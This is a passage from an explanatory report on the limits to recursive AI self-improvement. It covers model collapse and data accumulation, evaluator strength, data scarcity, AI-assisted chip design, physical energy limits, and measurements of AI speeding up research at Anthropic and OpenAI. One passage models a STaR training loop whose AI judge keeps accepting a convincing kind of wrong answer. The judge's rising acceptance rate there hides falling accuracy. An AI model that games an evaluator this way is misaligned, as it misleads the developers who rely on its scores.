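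The result changes if developers keep the old data. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two methods, one that replaces the data in each round and one that adds new synthetic data to everything collected so far. For linear regression, they proved that the error grows without limit when data is replaced but stays below a finite bound when it accumulates.

The same arithmetic applies to the simpler task of estimating an average. The first model estimates the true value from a batch of real measurements, with an expected squared error of v. It then generates an equally large batch centred on its estimate. If the second model learns only from this batch, it adds an independent error of the same expected size, so the expected squared error rises to 2v. After n rounds it is nv.

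Now suppose that every model learns from all the batches so far. In round i, the older i − 1 batches average exactly to the previous estimate. The new batch has a random error, but it makes up only 1/i of the data, so it moves the estimate by 1/i of that error. The expected squared error therefore grows by v/i², and after n rounds it is

v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum approaches π²/6, or about 1.645.

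| Rounds | Error with replacement | Error with accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | v |
| 2 | 2v | 1.25v |
| 10 | 10v | 1.550v |
| 100 | 100v | 1.635v |
| 1,000 | 1,000v | 1.644v |

Accumulating data limits the damage, but the first model, trained only on real data, remains the best in the series. Its successors approach an error about 64% higher than the first model's.

### Zenil's theorem

In January 2026 the computer scientist Hector Zenil published a theorem about models that train increasingly on their own output. It stated that if the share of outside information in the training data falls towards zero, such models inevitably degenerate, losing diversity and drifting away from the truth. A later revision, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), corrects this claim as too strong, because outside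 information can shrink towards zero and still provide unlimited correction in total.

In their simplest model, a share α of each round's data comes from outside and the rest from the current model. Ignoring sampling errors, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the outside data by 1 − α. If α is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4, the remaining gap after n rounds is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

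The gap approaches zero even though α does too. If α is instead 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16, the gap never falls below half its original size. The gap approaches zero only if the shares α add up to infinity. Gerstgrasser's result is similar, though in a different setting. The share of real data falls as 1/n, but the error stays bounded.

A narrower claim remains, that a system doesn't improve by imitating its own output. Zenil and colleagues argue that a self-improving system also needs to construct explicit programs, equations or other models and test them against something independent. They call this symbolic model synthesis, but a neural network that does it also qualifies.

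Training at the large AI companies does not meet the original theorem's assumption. Companies keep buying new data, and RLVR checks answers against sources outside the model. Zenil and colleagues also count experiments, proof checkers and retained evidence as outside correction, so a company could stop using human-written text and still not meet the assumption. A company that trained each model only on its predecessor's unfiltered text would come closer, but there is little reason to do that.

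A fixed answer key contains only a finite amount of outside information, and repeating the same problems adds none. This might contribute to plateaus like the one in the ScaleRL run, but it doesn't determine their height. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but self-play under those rules produced superhuman programs.

### The strength of the evaluator

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found that stronger evaluators are associated with stronger self-improvement. In one study they cite, nine language models revised translations of literary texts. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in accuracy. They also moved the texts towards the revising model's own way of writing instead of correcting the draft's errors.

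The pattern is plausible but doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Formal checkers are mostly available in mathematics and programming, where models might improve faster for other reasons, such as better training data. The survey also samples a very young literature, with 74% of its papers dating from 2026, and a single person classified them. It doesn't include evidence that companies haven't published.

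An unreliable evaluator can turn improvement into decline. In a method called STaR, for example, a model writes solutions and then trains on the successful ones. Suppose an AI judge decides which solutions are successful, and training copies the accepted answers perfectly. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, except for one kind of wrong answer that it always accepts, perhaps because it sounds especially convincing. At first, 10% of the model's answers are correct and 1% are of this always-accepted kind.

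| Training rounds | Correct answers | Convincing wrong answers | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 68% | 9% | 77% |
| 6 | 83% | 16% | 91% |
| 20 | 55% | 45% | 95% |
| 50 | 5% | 95% | 99.5% |

The judge's acceptance rate rises in every round, while the share of correct answers peaks after six rounds and then falls. A developer who saw only the acceptance rate would think the model was approaching its limit. With a checker that accepted only correct answers, one round would have been enough. If the judge accepted every kind of answer equally often, training would change nothing.

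Chen and colleagues point out that even with better evaluators, someone must still choose what is worth evaluating, and a proof checker can't be used to judge whether a theorem is interesting.

### Is scarce data a wall or a cost?

AI systems can cheaply produce large amounts of training data for skills that can be checked automatically, by writing many answers and keeping the correct ones. Other skills still require people to supply examples, tasks or judgements. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a disagreement over how much this reliance on people will slow recursive self-improvement.

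Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks AI systems will probably soon learn from much less data. People show that this is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. An efficient way of learning in one field could also work in others. Until then, companies can buy the data they need. "The market economy will find a way," Davidson told Transformer. Companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, compared with tens of billions on computing, and by some guesses they also use around 20% of their compute to generate data.

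Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. AI research depends on skills that people often can't put into words, such as running huge computing clusters and judging which experiments are worthwhile. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he expects that recording enough data would take months, that the first attempt would fail, and that developers would then need more time to learn how to use the data. He thinks such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

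Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says that human expertise is already a bottleneck. For example, to build tasks that teach models to resist malicious instructions, his company needs experts in attacking AI systems, and there are few to hire. He says that trying to go too fast only produces "slop". McIntyre has a commercial interest in the value of this work, but he also has direct experience of the problem.

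Reed and McIntyre both describe work that people can do, but only so fast, which is not a hard limit. Money can pay for more recordings and more experts, but it can't make a year-long project produce its results in a week. For skills that depend on those kinds of results, scarce data sets a minimum generation time. In Ord's model, such a minimum rules out a singularity but still allows exponential growth. The efficient learning Davidson describes could lower the minimum by reducing how many examples a model needs, though someone would still have to wait for the first ones.

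## Computers used to design computer chips

Engineers drew the layout of Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 (1971), by hand. It had 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion, and no team could design it without software that arranges the transistors, routes the wires between them and checks for mistakes. This software runs on earlier chips, so engineers use each generation of computers to design the next.

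Engineers have used computers to design the chips for newer computers for about half a century. In that time, the chips' clock speed has almost stopped rising, while the number of calculations they do per second has kept growing. Physics sets a minimum on the energy an ordinary chip needs for each calculation, but today's chips use far more than that.

### The clock-speed wall

A chip works in cycles, and its clock sets how many it completes per second. Intel's first Pentium ran at 66 million cycles per second (66 MHz) in 1993, and the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) in late 2004, almost 58 times as fast. Intel had planned a 4 GHz version but cancelled it. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip could briefly reach 6.2 GHz, only 1.6 times as fast as that Pentium 4.

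The problem was heat. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is

P = αCV²f

where f is the clock frequency, V is the supply voltage, C is the capacitance of the circuits (the charge they hold per volt), and α is the share of them that switch in each cycle.

In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM explained why smaller transistors need not make a chip hotter. If the voltage and every length shrink by a factor S, the capacitance of each transistor also falls by S, and the transistor can switch S times as fast. Its power is therefore multiplied by (1/S) × (1/S²) × S, or 1/S². S² times as many transistors fit into the same area, so the chip gives off as much heat as before. S was typically about 1.4 per generation, so designers got twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, for the same power.

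If the voltage stays the same, each smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one. The heat from a given area then doubles every generation, and after five generations it is 32 times as high.

*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains why the supply voltage stopped falling. A transistor turns on when its input passes a threshold voltage, but some current leaks through even below the threshold. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor leaks ten times as much for every 60 millivolts the threshold drops. That figure depends on temperature, not size, so making transistors smaller doesn't help. Designers could lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, but the transistors would then switch more slowly.

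Supply voltage fell roughly in step with transistor size from 5 volts in the mid-1990s until the 130-nanometre generation of about 2001. After that it fell slowly, if at all. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts supply voltage at roughly 0.7 volts.

Designers had also used up their safety margin. They had doubled the clock frequency in each generation, more than Dennard's rule allowed, partly by doing less work in each cycle. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that the heat per unit area had risen 30-fold.

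The limit on clock speed applies to chips with ordinary cooling and is not a hard limit on silicon. Hobbyists have run processors above 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium.

### More calculations per cycle

Chip designers got around the power wall by making chips do more calculations in each cycle. Suppose that halving a unit's clock frequency allows designers to lower its voltage from 1 volt to 0.7. Two such units do as much work as one at full speed, but use only 2 × 0.7² × ½ = 0.49 times the power.

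The saving is large because the last bit of speed takes the most energy. For a simple circuit of the 90-nanometre generation, Horowitz and colleagues calculated that a small increase in speed takes about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

This table compares the Pentium 4 with two AI chips. The third chip is Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom. The figures for Jalapeño come from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

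| Chip | Clock | Operations per cycle | Peak operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4 (2004) | 3.8 GHz | 4, on 32-bit numbers | 15 billion |
| H100 (2022) | 1.83 GHz | about 540,000, on 16-bit numbers | 989 trillion |
| Jalapeño (2026) | 1.70 GHz | about 2 million, on 8-bit numbers | 3,400 trillion |

The H100 runs at less than half the clock speed of the Pentium 4 but does about 65,000 times as many operations per second. Some of this gain comes from using shorter numbers, which need smaller circuits. On 32-bit numbers, the H100 can do about 67 trillion operations per second, still 4,400 times as many as the Pentium 4.

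Parallel units help only when a program has many independent calculations. AI models have many, because each entry in a matrix product can be calculated separately. Programs in which every step depends on the one before have sped up much less since 2004.

Energy efficiency has also kept improving, but more slowly. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to CV², where C is capacitance and V is voltage. With a scaling factor S of 1.4, this energy used to fall by a factor of S³, or about 2.8, in each generation. At constant voltage it falls only by a factor of S. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC gave almost the same figures for performance per watt, which improved 2.8 times per generation before voltage stopped falling and about 1.3 times afterwards.

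According to Ho and colleagues, the number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and every 2.7 years after that. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds faster progress among the best AI chips, whose energy efficiency doubles about every two years. These chips use more of their area for the calculations that AI models need and less for controlling those calculations.

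### What AI does in chip design

Designers turn a specification into code that describes what the chip does in each clock cycle. They test this code, convert it into a physical layout and send the layout to a factory, a step called tape-out. Software has automated much of this work for decades, and AI now automates more of it.

Google's AlphaChip learned by reinforcement learning to arrange blocks of circuits on a chip. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that AlphaChip had helped lay out the previous three generations of Google's AI chips. The Tom's Hardware article *Silicon is starting to design silicon* points out that AlphaChip doesn't decide what the blocks are or what the chip should do.

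OpenAI (2026) reports that Jalapeño, its chip with Broadcom, went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that OpenAI's own models sped up parts of the work. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts the usual time at two to three years. It isn't clear how much of the difference is due to AI, because Broadcom has long experience with custom chips and Jalapeño only has to run language models, not train them.

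OpenAI also compared some AI-assisted circuits with human-designed versions. AI improved one type of multiplier by 56% and an adding circuit by 10%, and it reduced the area of the matrix multiplication units by 10%. People chose the overall architecture.

The start-up Architect Labs claims to have gone further. It says that two people wrote the specification for its Redwood chip, and AI then wrote and tested the design in under two weeks. So far Redwood exists only on a reprogrammable chip, and nobody has manufactured it. The company projects that Redwood will do 3.4 times as much work per watt as a small NVIDIA computer.

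The makers of chip-design software advertise even larger speed-ups. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) collects their claims, all from the vendors or their customers. Cadence says its AI agents cut a five-week round of testing to less than a day. Synopsys claims its agents can produce tested code up to 50 times as fast as its older tools. But for the whole path from a specification to tested code, it claimed a speed-up of 2 times over a human team, or up to 5 in some cases. Fujitsu reported gains of 10% to 30% in writing the code.

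These figures have different baselines, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, they show smaller gains on larger tasks, as Amdahl's law predicts. Physical layout has sped up less than testing because a single run of the layout software can take days or weeks, and an agent has to wait for the result. Faster chips would shorten these runs, which makes this the most clearly recursive part of the loop.

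The agents can evaluate much of their work reliably, since established software checks whether the code meets the specification. Layout is harder to judge because a change may save power but make the chip larger or slower. A mistake found after the design is sent for manufacturing can delay the chip by months.

### The length of a generation

Once its design is finished, an advanced chip typically spends three to five months in the factory, where machines build up dozens of layers in sequence. Packaging and testing take several more weeks. If manufacturing takes six months in all and design takes two and a half years, a generation lasts three years. Cutting design time to nine months would shorten a generation to 15 months. Even if AI cut design time to zero, a generation would still take six months.

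In Ord's model, this sets a minimum generation time for any loop that needs new chips. Companies sometimes take longer than the minimum. HotHardware reports that the next version of Jalapeño is due in 2028, with yearly updates after that.

A new chip made with existing machines also takes six months. New factories take years to build, and the successor to today's lithography machines that Ord gives as an example took decades, so better designs can be ready long before the machines needed to make full use of them.

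### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing information must give off heat. A device that erases a bit has to end up in the same state, say 0, whether it held 0 or 1 before. It then has one possible state instead of two, so its entropy has fallen. Total entropy can't fall, so the device has to pass at least as much entropy to its surroundings as heat. For each bit, the minimum is

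E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this to estimate the best possible efficiency of an ordinary chip. One joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, so they could improve by a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

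The figure for today's chips is about right. At 700 watts, Jalapeño's peak speed corresponds to 4.9 × 10^12 operations per joule on 8-bit numbers and 1.9 × 10^13 on 4-bit numbers. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, gaining 6.5 orders of magnitude would take 44 years.

### Can an operation take only 10 erasures?

The assumption of 10 erasures is much less secure. Ho and colleagues describe a simple circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers, with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. An 8-bit version needs 64 AND gates with one output each and 56 adders with two outputs each. An ordinary chip overwrites all 176 outputs during the next multiplication. If each overwritten output counts as one erasure, the ceiling falls to 1.7 × 10^18 operations per joule, and 5.2 orders of magnitude remain instead of 6.5. To need only 10 erasures, the circuit would have to undo most of its intermediate steps without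 erasing them.

A reader commenting on the forum post *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* considers a far higher figure, a million erasures per operation, but questions whether it can be right. At that figure, today's chips would be only about 30 times less efficient than the limit.

Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the limit for present-day technology directly. Their model covers CMOS, the type of silicon circuit in nearly all chips, and adds up two costs:

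- **Switching transistors.** A transistor that stored a bit with only the minimum energy would constantly flip by accident. Reliable switching costs 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules, roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum. Each 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, depending on how much extra circuitry the chip needs to control the calculation.
- **Charging wires.** Chips contain kilometres of wire, and wires don't get easier to charge per unit of length as they get thinner. They probably use more energy than the transistors do.

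The central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times as efficient as the H100 after adjusting for the length of the numbers. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach the central estimate about 16 years after the H100.

Forethought accepts this as the limit of present technology. The other 4 or so orders of magnitude would need a different kind of device, and nobody knows whether engineers can build one that is fast, reliable and cheap enough.

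### Approaching Landauer's limit

Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's principle in an experiment published in 2012. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in more detail. The team stored one bit in the position of a microscopic bead, which could rest in one of two places, one for 0 and one for 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the two, pushed the bead towards one of them and raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead's motion to work out how much heat it gave off.

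When the researchers erased the bit more slowly, it gave off less heat, and the average levelled off at Landauer's minimum for long cycles. For slow erasure, the heat is approximately

Q = kT ln 2 + B/τ

where τ is the time the erasure takes and B depends on the device. If an erasure costs 10% more than the minimum, doing it ten times as fast costs twice the minimum, and doing it a hundred times as fast costs 11 times the minimum. The excess is zero only if τ is infinite. *Realizing Information Erasure in Finite Time* (2018) likewise notes that only an infinitely slow process can reach the bound exactly.

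Chips can approach Landauer's limit but never reach it, however good their design. The limit is an asymptote because of the physics of erasing information, not because of the choice of curve.

*Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) cites later tests of the principle on magnetic memory bits, a single atom and a tiny mechanical oscillator. The oscillator tests were designed to approach the bound quickly, which is possible because B can be much smaller for some devices than for others. Chips need to erase bits quickly because one clock cycle of an H100 lasts about half a nanosecond. *Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport* (2022) notes that fast erasure in practical computers generally uses far more energy than the minimum.

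Chip makers may reach economic limits well before physical ones. A slower chip can use less energy per operation, but its owner needs more chips to do the same work. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an H100 cost $30,000 to buy and about $3,000 to power for five years. At those prices, for each original chip, running two at half speed would cost another $30,000 and save at most $3,000 in electricity. Slower chips would make more sense if hardware became much cheaper and electricity did not.

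### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. If a computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, it doesn't have to erase anything. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that any computation can be done this way. The computer calculates the answer, copies it, and runs the calculation in reverse to clear its memory. If a trillion steps produce an answer of 1,000 bits, the computer may only need to erase those 1,000 bits to make room for the next answer.

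The number of operations per joule would then have no fixed ceiling. Real reversible circuits would still lose some energy in each step, and they lose less only when they run more slowly. They also need extra memory or steps, and Ho and colleagues note that chips would need substantial redesign.

The forum post *Bits per joule* argues that reversible and quantum computers can't beat a Landauer-type limit once the energy to set up, measure and reset them is included. This doesn't contradict Bennett's result, because the post measures how much a system learns per joule rather than how many operations it performs. A reversible computer could do any number of operations for each bit it finally stores, but storing new results in a finite memory would still require erasing old ones.

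### Forethought's estimate of the remaining room

Forethought combines the chip estimate with similar estimates for software and the number of chips. All are in orders of magnitude of effective compute and exclude human obstacles such as regulation.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | about 6 | Landauer's limit with 10 erasures per operation |
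| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | Energy from sunlight on Earth |
| Chip production in space | about 9 more | All the energy the Sun gives off |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and the software and production figures depend on some doubtful steps.

**Software.** Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations. It assumes that training GPT-6 will take 10^29, based on the growth in training from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If the two kinds of operation are equally useful, people learn with 5 orders of magnitude less computing. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 more because AI could have better data and better algorithms than the brain. This gives a range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

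Taken literally, 12 orders of magnitude would mean training a system as capable as GPT-6 with 10^17 operations. One H100 at peak speed could perform that many operations in under two minutes. The NanoGPT speedrun program of early 2025 needed about five times as many to match the smallest GPT-2. With 10^17 operations, a billion-parameter model could train on only 17 million tokens, about as much text as 130 long books.

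Nobody has proved that this is impossible, but the human brain is evidence only for the first 5 orders of magnitude. That figure depends on two uncertain numbers. If GPT-6 took 10^27 operations instead of 10^29, the brain's advantage would shrink to 3 orders of magnitude.

**Production.** Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. It assumes that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips 300,000 times as much energy, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude more.

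The factor of 3,000 is too high for ordinary solar panels. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy on average, so a 3,000-fold increase would take 60,000 terawatts. About 90,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the ground, and typical panels convert a fifth of it, so covering the whole planet, oceans included, would yield about 18,000 terawatts. Panels on 1% of the Earth's surface, an area about half the size of the United States, would yield 180 terawatts, or 9 times present energy use. Combined with the 100-fold rise in AI's share, that gives an increase of about 3 orders of magnitude.

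The estimates also don't cover how long the growth would take. The essay *The industrial explosion* tentatively suggests that, with present technology and plenty of AI labour, robots able to build more robots could double in number about once a year. If chip production and its power supply grew at that rate, a 300,000-fold increase would take about 18 years.

### Memory and electricity in 2026

None of these distant limits holds back AI chips in 2026. Developers are short of memory chips, electricity and connections to the power grid.

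AI chips keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Jalapeño has 216 gigabytes of HBM and can read up to 15.4 trillion bytes per second from it. With 4-bit numbers, it needs to do about 870 operations per byte read to use its full arithmetic speed. When a language model writes a token for one user, each weight is half a byte and is used in two operations, so the chip does only 4 operations per byte. It therefore has to serve more than 200 users at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck instead of memory.

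Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already booked its memory output for 2026, and Micron said in December that it had sold its entire 2026 supply of HBM. Manufacturers can switch production from ordinary memory to HBM, but HBM uses about three times as much silicon per bit, so switching leaves less memory for computers and phones. More factories would raise the limit, but they take years to build. Micron began building one in Idaho in 2023 and expected its first output in mid-2027.

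Electricity is scarce mainly where companies want to build. A gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could power at most 1.4 million Jalapeño chips, and fewer after allowing for cooling and networks. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company could end up with chips in storage because it had nowhere to plug them in.

Companies can often build a data centre faster than they can connect it to the grid, and new power plants also have to wait for a connection. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American plant completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation, compared with less than two years in 2008. Some AI companies avoid the wait by installing gas turbines on site, but turbine makers already have years of orders to fill.

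More efficient chips can ease the power shortage without a new grid connection. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, a site with a fixed power supply could double its computing power in about two years by replacing all its chips. The new chips would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

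## AI systems doing AI research

AI companies use their scarce chips for research as well as for training and running models. A researcher thinks of a change, codes it and runs an experiment to see whether it helps. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. If they speed it up, better models arrive sooner and can speed it up further. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion care more about this loop than any other.

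Experiments take computing power, so the strength of the self-improvement loop depends on how far extra researchers can make up for a fixed number of chips. Economists have estimated this from past data, with conflicting results. In 2026 an outside organisation measured the pace of progress inside a leading laboratory and found that it had roughly doubled.

### Labour and compute

Let L be the amount of research labour and K the number of experiments that the available chips can run, both equal to 1 at the start. One simple formula for research output is

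2LK / (L + K)

With K fixed at 1, this becomes 2L/(L + 1). Ten times the labour gives 1.82 times the output, and a hundred times gives 1.98. Output approaches its limit of 2 without reaching it, because the gap, 2/(L + 1), shrinks as L grows but never becomes zero.

This is a limit on the speed of research. A company close to it would still make discoveries, at almost twice the original rate, for as long as there were any left to make. New chips that allow twice as many experiments raise the limit from 2 to 4 times the original rate.

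The formula is a special case of one that economists often use:

Y = (½L^(1−1/σ) + ½K^(1−1/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Setting σ to ½ gives the formula above. When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and with K fixed at 1, output can't exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(LK), and output has no upper limit when σ is 1 or more.

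| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.69 | 5.33 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |

If research labour increases tenfold, output is nearly the same whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and other inputs, is 0.9 or 1, even though output has a ceiling in the first case and not in the second. A company that had increased its research labour tenfold could therefore learn little from its own output about whether a ceiling exists.

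Better software could raise the ceiling without new chips. If a new algorithm trains the same model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Labour and experiments then grow together, and so does output, even if σ is only ½. But this fails if researchers have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the biggest in use. Those models tend to grow until they use whatever compute a company has, so K does not grow.

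### Can labour replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, σ was above 1, meaning that labour and compute were substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models, they found that labour and compute were complements.

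The same history can support both results, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the economists' formula, a company that minimises its costs uses compute and labour in a ratio proportional to (price of labour / price of compute)^σ. Suppose compute becomes four times cheaper relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by using 16 times as much of it per researcher. Since 16 is 4², σ is 2. But suppose the leading models also take 16 times as much compute to train. A full-size experiment then costs four times as much relative to wages, and the laboratory runs as many per researcher as before. The higher price has not changed the ratio of experiments to researchers, so σ is 0.

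The sample was also small. Anthropic dates from 2021 and DeepSeek from 2023, so the four laboratories together provide fewer than 30 years of data. AI agents did little of the research in those years, and nobody can safely extrapolate from this data to a hundredfold increase in labour.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on compute as mixed. The limited data suggest that better software can't cause an explosion by itself if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether it does.

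Ideas also become harder to find. In Jones's growth model, AI labour outweighs this if software efficiency doubles more than once each time research effort doubles (λ/β > 1). Jones cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 doublings for three areas of AI research, but warns that they rely on limited data and simplified models.

Those estimates leave little margin if compute is scarce. In the formula 2L/(L + 1), a 1% increase in labour initially raises output by only 0.5%. If 1.9 is the return on labour and experiments together, the return on labour alone starts at 0.95 and falls as L grows.

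Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for an explosion despite these obstacles in a 2025 report for Forethought. They accepted that a shortage of compute would slow AI researchers, but doubted that it would stop them. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, and capable AI researchers might choose their experiments better or test more ideas on small models. Some improvements, such as better scaffolds, need hardly any training.

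Small experiments predict the results of large ones better in some cases than in others. The Muon optimiser carried over from the NanoGPT speedrun to very large models, but in the ScaleRL study, short trials would have led to the wrong conclusion about batch size.

**Tasks that need people.** A shortage of human labour could also hold research back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a large set of tasks that complement one another, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology lets the same chips do more AI work and reduces the share of tasks that need people.

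Under Amdahl's law, the share of research that people must still do limits how much AI can speed it up. If that share is a fifth, research can become at most five times as fast, however fast the AI is. If it is a tenth, the limit is ten times. Running more copies of the same AI therefore only brings research closer to the limit, while a more capable AI raises the limit by taking over more of the work. The paper's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't be used to determine whether a shortage of compute would stop self-improvement.

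Even fully automated research would include work that has to happen in sequence. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Philip Trammell argued that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI had taken over all research. A hundred agents can run a hundred experiments at once, but an experiment that depends on another's result has to wait for it, which is one reason to expect a minimum generation time.

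### What the companies report

Anthropic has published several measures of how much its own AI speeds up its work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it reported that its engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. It added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the eightfold increase in code still implies a large gain in research. Under standard economic models, coding agents more than double a researcher's total output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In one simple model, coding makes up a third of research and takes the same share of a researcher's time as before, so eight times as much code means 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa. The assumption about the code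 is a weak point, since a language model can easily write ten lines where a programmer would have written four.

Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

Employees give much higher estimates when asked how productive AI has made them. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model put the gain at about 12 times on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

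Researchers had criticised earlier surveys on similar grounds. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asked Anthropic to disclose the survey question and how long people had spent on it. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in its *Featured Research*, found a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, though METR doubted that the gain was even that large.

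Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In an extrapolation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and possibly to do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

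A share can't exceed 100%, and the forecast depends heavily on how the share approaches that ceiling. If it rises by 25 percentage points every six months, it will be 51% in February 2027. If its odds instead keep multiplying by 35 every six months, as they did when it rose from 1% to 26%, it will be 92% by then.

OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Humans still had to intervene in more than half of the 4- to 8-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

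### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its progress from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent over eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

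METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Earlier estimate by Anthropic, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR's estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
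| METR's estimate under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

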